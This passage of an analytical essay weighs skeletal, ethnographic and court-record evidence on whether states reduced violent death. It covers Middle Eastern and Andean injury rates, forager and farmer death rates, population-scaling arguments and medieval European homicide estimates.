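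If 3.2% of deaths were violent and 3% of people died each year, the rate of violent death would be about 96 per 100,000 people per year. Doubling it to account for fatal wounds that left no mark on bone gives roughly 190. That is well above any modern national murder rate, but only a third of the 595 that Thomson and Halstead found among stateless farmers described by anthropologists. Either Neolithic Europeans were less violent than recent farmers in New Guinea and Amazonia, or even more violent deaths left no mark on bone than Fibiger and her colleagues think.

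These farmers may have been more violent than the foragers before them. A list of injuries among European hunter-gatherers records 46 head injuries in a sample of perhaps 2,000 people, or about 2.3%, but many of the burials contain only fragments, so nobody knows how many skulls were complete enough to check. Evidence from the Baltic island of Gotland counts against farming itself as the cause. People there who lived largely by hunting and fishing during the Neolithic had head injuries at a rate of 10.4%, about the same as the farmers, although only one of the twelve injuries was fatal.

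New finds can change an average considerably. An early survey of 350 British skulls found injuries on 30 of them, or 8.6%. Later work added 106 skulls, 26 of them injured, which raised the rate to 12.3%. Archaeologists have also reinterpreted old finds. Of twelve Danish skulls that earlier researchers thought had been opened by surgery, eight turned out to have been struck.

### Twelve thousand years in the Middle East

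The best evidence from before and after the first states comes from the region where they arose. *Violence Trends in the Ancient Middle East between 12,000 and 400 BCE* (Baten, Benati and Sołtysiak, 2023) covers 3,539 skeletons of people aged 15 or over from Turkey, Iraq, Iran, Syria, Lebanon, Israel and Jordan. It counts head injuries above the hat-brim line and the few weapon wounds found elsewhere on the body. Of the 3,539 people, 323 (9.1%) had such an injury, healed or unhealed.

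The reference period is the Chalcolithic, or Copper Age, the time of the first cities and of what archaeologists call proto-states, whose rulers had little ability to settle disputes among their people. In the table, the Chalcolithic level of injury is set to 100. The comparison adjusts for differences between regions and between town and country, and for the higher injury rates at battle sites and royal tombs. The last column gives the difference from the Chalcolithic in standard deviations. Researchers usually call a difference above 0.8 large.

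| Period | Dates (BCE) | Skeletons | Injury index | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neolithic and earlier | 12,000–4500 | 1,186 | 26 | 1.19 |
| Chalcolithic | 4500–3300 | 581 | 100 | – |
| Early Bronze Age | 3300–2000 | 1,175 | 45 | 0.74 |
| Middle Bronze Age | 2000–1550 | 199 | 16 | 2.85 |
| Late Bronze Age | 1550–1200 | 65 | 204 (not significant) | – |
| Iron Age | 1200–400 | 333 | 33 | 1.00 |

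The index comes from taking the exponential of the published coefficients. It is only a rough guide to the number of injuries, because the researchers added a small constant to each share before taking logarithms. They describe the Middle Bronze Age result as a decline of about 6%, but this misreads the logarithm. The coefficient means that the Chalcolithic level was about six times the Middle Bronze Age level. The 95% confidence interval for the Middle Bronze Age is also wide, running from an index of 4 to one of 66.

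Baten and colleagues then added controls for drought, iron weapons, horses in warfare and the size of each settlement. These barely changed the Bronze Age results. The Early Bronze Age index stayed between 45 and 48, and the Middle Bronze Age index stayed between 14 and 18. Inequality is an unlikely explanation for the fall because it was rising at the time.

None of these controls measures the strength of the state, so the case that the state reduced violence depends on timing. Mesopotamian cities became centralised kingdoms around 2500 BCE, and violence was low while written laws and formal courts spread fastest, between 2400 and 1700 BCE. But long-distance trade peaked in the same centuries, so the skeletons can't show whether courts or trade kept violence low. Baten and his colleagues say they can't draw a causal conclusion from this timing or generalise from it to other regions.

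The evidence for the coincidence is also weakest in Mesopotamia, which matters most because it had the kingdoms and the law codes. The sample includes only 12 Chalcolithic skeletons from there. The fall in injuries from the Chalcolithic to the Early Bronze Age is clear in the Levant, but in Turkey, which supplied two-thirds of all the skeletons, the difference could be due to chance. Iran had the highest injury rate of the four regions, at 18.6%. It contributed 127 skeletons from the Chalcolithic, two from the Early Bronze Age and none from the Middle Bronze Age, so the raw average for the Middle East would have dropped even if no place had become safer. The statistical adjustment for region should correct this, but it relies on very little Iranian data.

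Baten and his colleagues suggest that Mesopotamian states partly redirected violence towards foreigners, since injuries were rarer in Mesopotamia than along its eastern borders, where its kings boasted of campaigning. Those borders faced Iran, but with only two Iranian skeletons from the Bronze Age, the study provides almost no evidence of what Mesopotamians did to their neighbours.

Bronze weapons became much more common in graves after 3000 BCE, just as head injuries declined. If fighters were switching from clubs, which break skulls, to daggers, which often miss bone, head injuries could have declined without any fall in killing. In Europe, though, Baten and another colleague had found that the same measure agreed well with written records of homicide and of nobles killed in battle, many of whom died of stab wounds. Burial customs could also have biased the sample, but if Bronze Age people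 buried warriors with special care, the sample should contain too many injured men from that period, and the real decline would be larger than the measured one.

The rise in violence after 1550 BCE is the least certain finding. The Late Bronze Age result depends on 65 skeletons. The Iron Age was more violent than the Middle Bronze Age low, but with all controls included, it was almost exactly as violent as the Early Bronze Age. Drought, burned cities and the collapse of several states could have made life more dangerous, and so could the Assyrian empire, which expanded by conquest and deported whole populations. We can't tell from the bones which of these did more harm.

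### The Andes, with and without states

South America offers a separate test, because its states developed without contact with those of the Middle East. Arkush's *Andean Cranial Trauma Dataset* (2022) compiles published counts of head and face injuries from across the central Andes. The newsletter essay *Broken Skulls and the State!* summarises the sequence she found. After about 400 BCE, injuries increased and people built fortified settlements on hilltops, which suggests that small communities were raiding each other. Between 1000 and 1450 CE, more than 30% of skeletons in some highland regions had injuries. Violence seems to have declined from the mid-fifteenth century, when the Incas conquered the region and suppressed wars between its communities.

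This looks like good evidence for Hobbes, and skeletons from the Nazca highlands of Peru seem to strengthen the case. According to *Leveraging Multi‐Isotope Systems to Investigate Conflict*, the average number of head injuries per person there rose from 0.10 to 0.80 after about 1000 CE, when the Wari empire had fallen and no large state had replaced it. In the later period, 38% of people had a skull fracture and 13% had one from around the time of death. Women, children and old people often had wounds on the back of the head, as if attackers had ambushed them or caught them running away.

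But Wari rule did not bring peace everywhere. *Trauma and violence in the Wari empire of the Peruvian Andes* reports head injuries in 26%, 31% and 33% of adults at three sites from the time of the empire, and suggests that the empire may have contributed to the violence. These rates are close to those of the hillfort period that followed. The Nazca skeletons alone would suggest that the empire kept the peace, so the conclusion depends on which sites are studied.

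McCool, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Climate stability and low population pressure predict peaceful interactions over 10,000 years*, tested the Leviathan idea on all of Arkush's data, which covered 7,983 adults, 21.3% of whom had an injury. They classed each person as living outside a state, in a state, or in the Inca empire, and estimated the climate and population density each had experienced. They then used a machine-learning model to predict who would go uninjured. Because the skeletons lack precise dates, they ran the model a thousand times each for the coast and the interior, using different possible dates each time.

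Living under a state lowered the predicted chance of an uninjured life by about one percentage point at most, a small effect in the opposite direction from the one Hobbes claimed. Higher population density lowered it by more than ten points, and a stable climate was associated with less violence. The model was only moderately good at distinguishing injured from uninjured people. Given one of each, it identified them correctly a little over two-thirds of the time, compared with half by chance.

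McCool and his colleagues call their result on states tentative. Their three categories don't separate states with working courts from those that merely collected tribute, and some of the classifications are disputable. Controlling for population density may also hide part of states' effect, if people live closer together because a state protects them or forces them to. Still, a large and general reduction in violence under states should have appeared in a sample this size, and it didn't.

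Averaging men and women together may hide a real benefit for women. Thomas Snyder and Elizabeth Arkush examined 8,607 Andean adults in *Political organization and gender predict violence in the Andean archaeological record* (2024). In independent communities, men and women were equally likely to have potentially lethal head wounds. In states, the risk was much lower for women but no lower for men. The reduction among women was slight for head injuries of all kinds, and Snyder played down the overall effect in UC Davis' announcement of the study, *Being Part of a ‘Civilization’ Only Reduces Violence If You’re a Woman*. One plausible reason for the difference between the sexes is that states replaced raids on villages, in which anyone might die, with battles between armies of men.

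No state ever arrived on the coast of the Atacama Desert. Standen and colleagues examined the skeletons of 288 adults from fishing communities near Arica, spread over 10,000 years before Europeans came. Roughly a quarter of the adults from the earliest 6,000 years had injuries consistent with violence. The level of violence stayed about the same throughout the 10,000 years, but the injuries became much more lethal from about 1000 BCE and remained so until the end of the record. Chemical traces in the bones indicate that few of the people came from elsewhere, so the fighting was probably between local groups.

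Standen and her colleagues suggest that the lack of central government helps explain the violence. It may explain why violence didn't fall over the long term, but it can't explain why violence became deadlier, because the coast lacked a state both before and after the change. Farmers had begun to settle in the neighbouring valleys at about that time, and llama caravans were bringing in valuable goods, so the fishers had new rivals and more to fight over. The sample is also small, with 136 people from the first 6,000 years, or about one for every 44 years, so it could easily miss a long peace or a short war.

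### The wider pattern

In *Broken Skulls and the State!* (2026), the criminologist Manuel Eisner and his co-author Peng reviewed skeletal evidence. They found that roughly 10–25% of adults across Europe, the Andes, the Levant, northern China and Mesoamerica had head injuries. The rate was about 11% in Neolithic Europe, 12–15% in South America before European contact, and over 25% in the southern Levant. Men had two to four times as many injuries as women.

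Those regional figures shouldn't be used to rank the regions, because the studies counted different injuries. The Andean dataset includes facial injuries, which Baten and his colleagues left out because they are often accidental, and the Atacama study includes broken ribs and arms. Comparisons within one dataset are much more reliable.

According to *The state reduces violence, though unevenly so*, an article in another newsletter, Stats and Society, the review put the average rate of perimortem head injuries (those from around the time of death) in ordinary burials at only 1–3%. This is far below Pinker's figure of 15% for violent deaths among prehistoric skeletons. Hidden wounds could explain part of the gap, but to explain all of it they would have to be several times as common as visible ones.

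Eisner and Peng found no steady decline in violence from prehistory onwards. According to Stats and Society's report of their work, violence rose and fell repeatedly, often as states consolidated, broke down or changed in quality. Some of the highest levels came during civil wars and the collapse of empires, but in the southern Andes the lowest levels came among settled communities without a state. This pattern supports Hobbes's fear of collapse more than his belief that life without a state must be violent. However, linking violence to changes in states is easy to do afterwards with almost any data, since most regions had some state rising or falling at any given time. A stricter test would use evidence of courts, taxes and buildings to estimate when each state was strong before examining the skulls.

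### Who ends up in the cemetery

These figures describe only people whose burials survived long enough for archaeologists to find. Some Neolithic communities left their dead in the open, and others piled bones together in shared tombs, where nobody can match a skull to an arm. Cremation destroys most of the evidence.

Massacre sites make it harder to estimate how common violence was. At sites of mass violence in Neolithic Europe, around half of the skeletons have injuries. For example, if 3% of the skeletons in nine ordinary cemeteries had lethal wounds and 50% of those in one massacre pit did, with a hundred skeletons at each site, the pooled rate would be 7.7%, more than double the ordinary rate. Leaving out the pit would ignore real victims, but including it would exaggerate the danger if archaeologists are more likely to find, dig and publish massacres than ordinary cemeteries. Arkush's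 data exclude massacre deposits and sacrificed captives, so they are better evidence about everyday violence than about killing by rulers.

State armies bias the skeletal evidence in favour of the Leviathan hypothesis. A man who died in a village raid was probably buried in the village cemetery, while a soldier who died on campaign may lie hundreds of kilometres away or have no grave. As wars moved further from home, local cemeteries would have held fewer of the war dead, even if just as many people were dying.

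The dating is also coarse. The Chalcolithic lasted 1,200 years and the Early Bronze Age 1,300, so an average over either could combine several peaceful centuries with a few very violent decades. Centralised kingdoms appeared in Mesopotamia only around the middle of the Early Bronze Age. If injuries had already fallen by then, something else must have started the decline, but averages over whole periods can't show which came first.

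### What to make of the peak

The Middle Eastern peak counts against the simple version of the Leviathan hypothesis, in which people become safer as soon as they have rulers. Injuries were most common just when rulers first appeared, and they stayed high for about a thousand years. But the hypothesis requires rulers who can punish private violence, which proto-states mostly couldn't do, and Tilly's account of European kings allows for a violent start. On that reading, creating states made violence worse at first but led to the fall in the Bronze Age.

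This defence needs evidence of weak government other than the violence itself. The Middle East provides it, because the law codes, courts and administrative records that mark a capable state appeared after the peak in violence. The fall in injuries therefore gives the narrower hypothesis some support, though the Andean results make it doubtful that the effect was general.

How much violence fell depends on the period used for comparison. The Middle Bronze Age appears much less violent than the Chalcolithic. Compared with the Neolithic villages, whose index was 26, the Early Bronze Age was still more violent, at 45, and the Middle Bronze Age, at 16, was lower by less than the margin of error. The first capable states may have done little more than undo a rise in violence that began as cities and rulers emerged.

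## Stateless peoples compared with modern states

Anthropologists who lived among stateless peoples could ask who had killed whom. Researchers can use the anthropologists' records, as well as skeletons, to compare how violent life was with and without a government.

### How Keeley and Pinker reached 15%

The modern comparison began with the archaeologist Lawrence Keeley, whose *War Before Civilization* (1996) combined excavation reports with anthropologists' records. According to Turchin's *The War over War*, Keeley accused archaeologists of "pacifying the past" by refusing to see evidence of prehistoric warfare, and found that death rates from war were about ten times as high in pre-state societies as in the twentieth century. Only 12 of the 90 societies he sampled fought rarely or never. Most of the really peaceful ones were small nomadic bands, who could walk away from an attacker, whereas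 farmers who fled lost their houses, fields and stored food.

Pinker took much of his data from Keeley and added figures from the economist Samuel Bowles and the historian Azar Gat. He calculated that violence accounted for an average of 15% of deaths at 21 archaeological sites, 14% among recent hunter-gatherers, and 24.5% among other tribal peoples, including those that mixed hunting with gardening.

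The 15% is a poor estimate of how violent humans were before farming, though many readers took it as one and it became the best-known number in the debate. Thomson and Halstead point out that the most violent site on the list, Crow Creek, holds the victims of a massacre of farmers. Only three of the 21 sites date from before the end of the last ice age, and none is in East Asia or Oceania. All 21 are group burials, which probably include more massacres than single graves do. But hidden wounds mean the true share at those sites must have been higher.

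### Choosing the foragers

Thomson and Halstead wanted recent foragers who lived as much as possible like people before farming. They used a list by the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who had started with 339 foraging peoples and excluded those whose way of life depended on something that didn't exist 45,000 years ago. He removed mounted hunters, fur trappers who supplied trading posts, and forest peoples who traded meat for their neighbours' crops. He also removed settled foragers with ranks and chiefs. From the 150 or so remaining, he picked 49 that anthropologists had described well, preferably soon after first contact. Nearly half of the 49 live in the Arctic.

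Usable death rates exist for only eight of the 49. They range from 6.6 violent deaths per 100,000 people per year among the Hadza of Tanzania to 330 among the Murngin of northern Australia. Because the highest rate is fifty times the lowest, the median of 124 is hardly typical.

Some of the eight figures are also very rough. The anthropologist Lloyd Warner counted 100 Murngin war deaths over 20 years, felt sure that he had missed some, and doubled the total. The Hadza figure leaves out killings by neighbouring peoples. The Yaghan of Tierra del Fuego were dying out when observers recorded their deaths, and their numbers fell from about 3,000 to about 400. The median gives some protection against such errors. For example, halving the Murngin rate would leave it above 124, so the median would not change. But as far as Thomson and Halstead know, none of the eight figures includes the killing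 of infants, and the median cannot correct for an omission common to them all.

### Correcting the bones

Thomson and Halstead reworked Gómez and his colleagues' worldwide collection of skeletons, sorting it by whether people farmed. This moved 1,559 Japanese skeletons and more than 7,000 American ones out of periods that the original study had treated as later. Of the 13,732 skeletons from before farming, 265 (1.9%) showed lethal violence, compared with 646 (5.2%) of the 12,477 from early stateless farmers.

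They then had to guess how many killings the bones conceal. They assumed that 20% of killings left no mark on the skeleton, and that decay had since destroyed the evidence in 30% of the rest (more for the oldest skeletons). Only 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of killings would then still be visible, so the observed share has to be divided by 0.56:

early farmers: 5.2% ÷ 0.56 ≈ 9.2%

before farming: 1.9% ÷ 0.56 ≈ 3.4%

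At the typical forager death rate of 3% a year, these shares convert to about 277 violent deaths per 100,000 people per year for early farmers and 103 for people who lived before farming. Thomson and Halstead say that much of this correction is guesswork.

### Six rates

Pinker welcomed their analysis, although it lowered his estimates, and quoted six of its rates in support of his main claim.

| Population | Violent deaths per 100,000 per year | Basis |
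|---|---|---|
| Recent hunter-gatherers | 124 | Median of eight societies |
| People before farming | 103 | 13,732 skeletons, corrected |
| Recent subsistence farmers | 595 | Median of small-scale societies |
| Early farmers | 277 | 12,477 skeletons, corrected |
| Twentieth century | 75 | War and genocide, plus a guess for murder |
| Twenty-first century, 2000–2019 | 8 | War and murder |

These figures match the original analysis. Thomson and Halstead give 124, 595 and 75 in their text, and the two skeletal rates can be calculated from their counts. They also say that before farming, people died by violence at more than 13 times the 2000–2019 rate, which is consistent with a figure of 8.

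Some of the six rates support Pinker's claim better than others. For foragers, the gap between the rate of violent death without a state and the twentieth century's rate is small enough that reasonable changes to the estimates could eliminate it. At the lower end of Thomson and Halstead's corrected range, only 2.4% of people before farming died by violence. That converts to 72 per 100,000 per year, slightly below the twentieth century's 75. In addition, more than half of the skeletons from before farming come from central California.

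The gap for farmers is much harder to remove. Eight possible massacre sites account for 268 of the 646 early farmers who died violently. Excluding those victims lowers the observed share of violent deaths to about 3.1%. Using the smallest correction for hidden killings as well gives a rate of about 115 per 100,000 per year, which is still about 50% higher than the twentieth century's 75. Lowering the farmers' rate to 75 would also require assuming that fewer than 2% of them died each year, which implies a life expectancy of around 50, while estimates for most of human history are closer to 30.

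The size of the difference in violence between farmers and foragers is less certain, because it depends heavily on a few sites. At three sites of the Basketmaker people in the American Southwest, 123 of 199 skeletons show signs of lethal violence. The Basketmakers gradually changed from foraging to growing maize, and Thomson and Halstead count these three communities as farmers because they relied heavily on maize. Counting them as foragers would cut the ratio of farmer to forager violence from 2.7 to about 1.5.

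### Medicine and the short recent record

Thomson and Halstead doubt that people in the twentieth century were less violent than foragers, even though fewer of them died by violence, because medicine had improved. If better medicine saved two in every five people who would otherwise have died of their injuries, the rate of violent death without it would have been about the same as the foragers'. Medicine could plausibly have saved that share of people with stab or battlefield wounds, but it did little for people whom governments shot or gassed.

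The twenty-first century's figure of 8 covers only twenty years, so it is weak evidence about the rest of the century. If every other year stayed at 8, a war would have to kill about 6.7% of the world's population, or roughly 540 million of today's eight billion people, to raise the century's average to 75. Thomson and Halstead cite estimates of about a one in ten chance of a war between great powers in the next thirty years, and such a war could involve nuclear weapons.

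### A rise, then a fall

The sociologist Tibor Rutar argues in *Establishing an inverted U-shaped pattern of violence and war* (2024) that rates of violent death were fairly low among nomadic foragers, rose steeply as people settled down, and fell again under states. He thinks that people who say early humans rarely fought wars and people who say stateless societies were very violent are often describing different parts of this pattern, so both can be right.

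Rutar found an average of 488 violent deaths per 100,000 people per year in a table of 29 stateless societies of every type. Adding ten foraging societies that the table had left out lowered the average to 413, and correcting inflated figures for the Ache and Hiwi lowered it to 378. Nomadic foragers alone averaged about 122. Between 1400 and 2000, wars and other armed conflicts killed an average of 18.8 people per 100,000 per year worldwide. That figure excludes murder, which added around 13 between 1425 and 1825 in the European countries with long records.

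Both the 122 and Thomson and Halstead's 124 rely heavily on data compiled by the anthropologist Robert Kelly, so the 122 is not a fully independent check on the 124. Rutar's figure for states is probably too low, since some fifteenth-century wars must have gone unrecorded. It also hides large variation over time. The fifteen-year average of conflict deaths reached 164 per 100,000 people per year in the early seventeenth century and 175 in the first half of the twentieth. In both periods, the world's death rate from conflict alone was higher than the nomadic foragers' average for all violence.

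Rutar finds no lasting fall in war deaths from one century to the next between 1400 and 1950, although governments became vastly more powerful. The decline came after the Second World War. His comparison shows that people in modern states have mostly been safer than recent stateless farmers, but not that people became steadily safer as states grew stronger. It also doesn't show when the fall in violence began. Rutar cites Gómez and his colleagues in support of his curve, but in their data the share of deaths from violence was highest in the Iron Age and the Middle Ages, long after the first states formed.

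### Were the stateless cases well chosen?

Pinker's critics in anthropology object mainly to his choice of cases. In *Pinker's List*, Ferguson (2013) challenges the idea that war was common enough throughout human evolution to shape our psychology. According to Stats and Society's *Pinker is wrong and correct about human war and violence*, Ferguson argues for removing several of Pinker's archaeological cases because they are duplicates, highly unusual, or single violent deaths, which aren't enough to show a war. He also used later work by Gómez and his colleagues against the high estimates, noting in Scientific American's *War Scholar Critiques New Study of Roots of Violence* that they found about 2% of deaths in the earliest populations to be violent, compared with the usually cited 15–25%. In *Hunter-gatherers on the best-seller list*, Lee (2014) also finds serious flaws in how Pinker and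 like-minded writers treat violence among foragers.

Another critic, the anthropologist Douglas Fry, worked with Patrik Söderberg to compile records of 148 lethal events in 21 nomadic foraging societies. In 55% of the events, one person killed one other person, and ten of the societies had no event with more than one killer. The usual motives were jealousy, quarrels and revenge. In another sample, Fry classed 20 of 28 nomadic foraging societies as having no war. Boehm, however, found fighting between bands in 59% of the societies on his list, partly because he counted single acts of revenge against another band. Stats and Society has become less sure of Fry's results since the anthropologist Luke Glowacki criticised both of Fry's studies in 2025.

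A total rate of violent death includes killings whether or not they count as war, although the distinction matters a great deal for theories of human nature. The personal killings that Fry describes are also close to what Hobbes had in mind. Nomadic foragers usually have no one with the authority to settle a quarrel, so the people involved either move apart or fight. Richard Lee recorded 22 killings among the !Kung of southern Africa, half of them connected in some way to two dangerous men. Other people eventually killed both men. Boehm found reports of such executions in nearly half of the societies on his list. Stateless people do punish killers, but sometimes only after several deaths, and an execution may lead to more revenge.

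Pinker replies that he was testing the effect of states, so foragers were only one of the groups he needed. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants to replace his whole sample with nomadic foragers. But it doesn't justify duplicates or badly sourced figures, and if he relies on it, he can't claim that the 15% figure describes most of human history.

In Why Evolution Is True's *Steve Pinker on John Horgan's view of war* (2016), Pinker also argues that some opponents deny ancient warfare because they wrongly think a long history of war would make war permanent. He asks how scattered remains from thinly spread bands could be "overwhelming evidence" that war is a recent invention. The remains are too sparse to show either that war is recent or that it was common in the distant past. Thomson and Halstead's collection has only 154 skeletons that are definitely more than 14,000 years old, two of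 which show lethal violence.

Gat's reply relies on Australia, where people across the whole continent lived by foraging until the British arrived in 1788. He calls it a laboratory for studying foragers with no farmers or states around them, and argues that they fought a great deal. One study of early accounts from the Murray River, in the south-east, found that open battles seldom killed many people, but secret revenge attacks and night raids were a major cause of death. Of Thomson and Halstead's eight societies, the three Australian ones rank first, second and fourth for violent death. However, Fry disputes Gat's reading of the evidence, and the peoples of Australia's Western Desert seem to have fought much less. Many of the early accounts also come from settlers who knew little about Aboriginal life, at a time when other settlers were hunting Aboriginal people down.

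### Violence where states were expanding

Anthropologists nearly always arrived after traders, soldiers, missionaries or settlers. Critics of Pinker's sample argue that many of the killings it counts as stateless therefore happened where an expanding state was taking land and spreading disease. The clearest examples are the Ache killed by Paraguayans and the Hiwi killed by Venezuelans. Contact could also cause fighting between stateless peoples, for instance by pushing one group into another's territory, and researchers can't exclude those deaths just by checking the killer's nationality.

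But contact with a state could also reduce killing. In the Andaman Islands, the British hanged a man for murder, and the anthropologist Alfred Radcliffe-Brown reported that no murders followed. Killings also seem to have fallen among the !Kung, the Inuit and the Ache as they came under government influence, and Thomson and Halstead think this was common among foragers. The archaeologist Steven LeBlanc concludes that the foragers anthropologists met were more peaceful than their ancestors. If he is right, 124 is too low for foragers with no state nearby.

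These changes within one people are in some ways better evidence for the Leviathan hypothesis than the averages, because they don't compare societies as different as Arctic hunters and modern Danes. They are still only suggestive, because the same peoples were often also settling down, taking up wage work or joining churches, and we have few reliable counts from before the change.

Two kinds of evidence avoid part of the contact problem. The anthropologists Robert Walker and Drew Bailey collected 1,145 violent deaths from 44 societies in lowland South America, leaving out every killing by outsiders. Only 9% of the victims died in fights within a village, while 42% died in fighting between communities that shared a language and culture, and 49% in fighting between different peoples. Attackers nearly always struck by surprise, and an attacker died in only 2% of the events. Revenge was by far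 the most common motive. So even when killings by settlers are not counted, these societies had plenty of raiding for a state to suppress.

The other evidence comes from the skeletons of early farmers, most of whom died thousands of years before Europeans began founding colonies. Their estimated rate of 277 is less than half the 595 for recent stateless farmers. Contact with Europeans may explain some of the difference, although the correction for hidden killings could also be too small. The fairer baseline for judging the effect of states is probably 277, which is still nearly four times the twentieth-century rate.

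### Does population size explain the difference?

Other critics accept the numbers but dispute what they mean. The anthropologists Dean Falk and Charles Hildebolt compared war deaths in 11 chimpanzee communities, 24 stateless human groups, 19 countries that fought in the First World War and 22 that fought in the Second. Florida State University's announcement, *Modern civilization doesn't diminish violence* (2017), reports that the share of people who died each year fell as population size increased, and that the same was true of chimpanzees. Falk and Hildebolt concluded that people in small societies are no more violent than people in states, but are more vulnerable because one successful raid can kill a large part of a small group. In Scientific American's *Steven Pinker*, an article about the dispute, Falk compares this vulnerability to that of someone walking down a dark alley alone instead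 of sitting in a football crowd.

Oka, Kissel and colleagues (2017), in *Population is the main driver of war group size and conflict casualties*, suggest a reason for the pattern. In a village, almost every able-bodied man can fight when he has to and then go back to his garden. A state has to train, feed, arm and house its soldiers, so it can keep only a small part of its population under arms.

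In their example, a society of 300 people with 100 fighters and a country of 10 million with an army of 50,000 each go to war and lose a tenth of their fighters.

| | Village society | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 300 | 10,000,000 |
| Fighters | 100 (33%) | 50,000 (0.5%) |
| Deaths | 10 | 5,000 |
| Deaths per 100,000 people | 3,333 | 50 |

In this example, fighters from the village and the country are equally likely to die, and the country loses 500 times as many people. Yet the average villager is about 67 times as likely to die as the average citizen of the country, entirely because a larger share of villagers fight. Someone who looked only at the last row of the table might wrongly conclude that the villagers were far more violent.

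For real societies, Oka and colleagues fitted two equations, in which P is population, W is the number of fighters and C is the number of deaths in a conflict, including civilians:

W = 0.10 × P^0.86

C = 0.04 × W^1.18

The exponent of 0.86 means a society with ten times the population has about 7.2 times as many fighters, so the share who fight is 28% smaller. The exponent of 1.18 means a conflict with ten times the fighters causes about 15 times the deaths. Oka and colleagues had not expected deaths per fighter to rise. They think the most likely reason is that wars between large societies destroy food supplies and public services, and that armies sometimes set out to kill civilians. In Nigeria's Biafran war, about 150,000 people fought and around a million died, most of them civilians who starved or fell ill.

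Together, the two equations imply that ten times the population means 7.2 times the fighters, and therefore about 10.3 times the deaths, so the share of people who die in a conflict hardly changes with population. This calculation is rough because the equations come from different sets of data, and the first set includes countries at peace. When Oka and colleagues looked directly at countries in the two world wars, a country with ten times the population lost about 6.6 times as many people, so the share of its people who died was about a third lower. The equations describe one conflict at a time, but a person's yearly risk also depends on how often conflicts happen.

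Pinker rejects the emphasis on population. He told Scientific American that India lost far fewer people than the Soviet Union in the Second World War because Hitler invaded the Soviet Union and India was thousands of miles from the main fighting. He also thinks the data are too scattered to support a law.

Even if the scaling pattern is real, it doesn't refute the claim that people in states are safer. Oka and colleagues accept that a randomly chosen person is less likely to fight or die in a conflict as populations grow. They dispute that better institutions or gentler people explain this. After allowing for population size, they found no significant difference between small societies and modern states with conscription or a war under way. However, they had only 18 small societies, with widely varying results, so they could easily have missed a real difference. Nam Kim, one of the researchers,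 says in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's announcement that their findings suggest people in modern states are "not necessarily more or less violent" than people in smaller societies. People in states could still be safer, because a person's risk can fall without anyone becoming less violent.

The size of a group also depends on the state. Ten million people could instead live in about 33,000 separate villages of 300. If every village fought one war like the one in the table, 333,000 people would die, compared with 5,000 when a single country of the same size fought one. The country's low rate depends on its villages not fighting each other, and according to the Leviathan hypothesis, a state prevents such fighting. So the scaling argument partly describes how a state makes people safer. It is limited as a test because large populations nearly always have governments, which makes it hard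 to separate the effect of size from the effect of being governed.

### How societies treat their enemies

A state that protects people from their neighbours may still kill outsiders. In *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies*, Basava (2025) examined whether larger and more centralised societies were more or less restrained in war. The study covers 73 societies, from nomadic bands to empires, and scores each by which enemies its fighters tended to kill. It groups enemies by sex and by age, as infants, children, younger adults or older adults. Scores range from 1 for societies that killed only younger men to 8 for those that killed everybody.

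A society's complexity, measured by population, levels of government and centralisation, made almost no difference to the score. A one-unit rise in the complexity index changed the score by −0.13, with a 95% interval from −0.83 to 0.58. Indiscriminate killing was common, with fighters in 33 of the 73 societies at least sometimes killing enemies of every age and both sexes. Some stateless peoples did limit killing, such as the Mae Enga of New Guinea, who had rules protecting women, children, the wounded and refugees.

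Earlier studies disagreed. The anthropologist Keith Otterbein compared 42 societies and found that centralised ones were more likely to kill women and children. A study of eastern Africa found that states committed more atrocities than stateless societies in internal wars, but were not significantly more likely to kill enemies in external ones. Basava's result gives little support to the idea that civilisation makes armies kinder or crueller.

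The result does not rule out an effect of complexity. Basava chose societies with usable descriptions of warfare rather than a random sample, and the interval includes moderate effects in either direction. The score also records which kinds of people fighters killed, not how many, so a raid that wiped out a hamlet and a campaign that wiped out a province could both score 8.

Societies that conquered and absorbed others scored about one point higher than those that didn't, after allowing for complexity and military organisation. The interval, from −0.21 to 2.20, only just includes zero, so the difference may be due to chance. It does fit Otterbein's finding that despotic early states used terror to strengthen their rule. The study leaves out wars between nation states from the First World War onwards, so it can't show how the governments with the greatest power to kill treated their enemies.

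## European court records and the fall in murder

European court records, some of which begin before 1300, allow a different test of the Leviathan hypothesis than skeletons and anthropologists' reports do. They cover places that already had rulers, so historians can check whether murder fell as those rulers grew stronger.

### From a coroner's roll to a homicide rate

In medieval England, anyone who came across a killing had to raise the hue and cry, a shout for help in catching the killer. The coroner, a royal official, then assembled a jury of local men to establish what had happened. He usually noted the weapon, the wound and how long the victim had taken to die. Historians turn such notes into a homicide rate, which covers both murder and manslaughter:

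homicide rate = recorded killings ÷ (years covered × population)

A London court of 1278 recorded 145 killings from the previous 25 years (Eisner 2003, *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime*). That is 5.8 a year in a city of about 40,000 people, or roughly 15 per 100,000.

Lost records can badly distort this calculation. The coroners' rolls for the City of London in the early fourteenth century record 142 homicides, according to the University of Cambridge's *The historical background*, but they survive for only nine years out of about forty. With 80,000 inhabitants, the rate is 142 ÷ (9 × 80,000), or about 20 per 100,000 per year. Dividing by all forty years instead gives 4.4, which seems to be how the online magazine Big Think got its rate of about 4.5.

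Historians have also made the opposite mistake. A study of medieval Nuremberg left out every year with no recorded homicide, assuming the records were incomplete, and arrived at rates of 20 to 65. Schwerhoff and colleagues, in *Hard numbers*, put back the years in which the same records listed other crimes, and the average fell to 7.5. They found that researchers elsewhere had also treated low counts as gaps in the records and high counts as accurate.

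Population estimates cause errors just as large. In the late sixteenth century, Rome's barber-surgeons and other healers had to report suspicious wounds, and they registered about 30 killings a year. But Rome grew from about 50,000 people in 1570 to perhaps 140,000 within a decade, so the homicide rate could be 60 per 100,000 using the smaller population or 21 using the larger one. In England, an early study assumed that Hertfordshire had 12,000 people in the late sixteenth century. Demographers now think it had about 58,000, which cuts the county's homicide rate for the early seventeenth century from 17.4 to 3.6 per 100,000.

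Some of these corrections make the long fall in homicide larger. Recent estimates of England's medieval population are lower than earlier ones, which raises the medieval homicide rates. Trial records also miss killers who escaped. In Amsterdam, a comparison with inspections of dead bodies suggests that as few as 10% of homicides led to a trial. As courts got better at catching killers, they recorded a larger share of killings, so trial records should understate the fall.

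Schwerhoff and his colleagues conclude that nobody has proved a decline since the late Middle Ages, although they accept that homicide fell in several well-documented places in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. They are right that the medieval rates are too rough for precise comparisons. But Eisner's medieval average is more than twenty times his average for the twentieth century, and even their own figure for Nuremberg is five times that twentieth-century average. The size of the fall is very uncertain, but the kinds of error they describe probably don't explain all of it.

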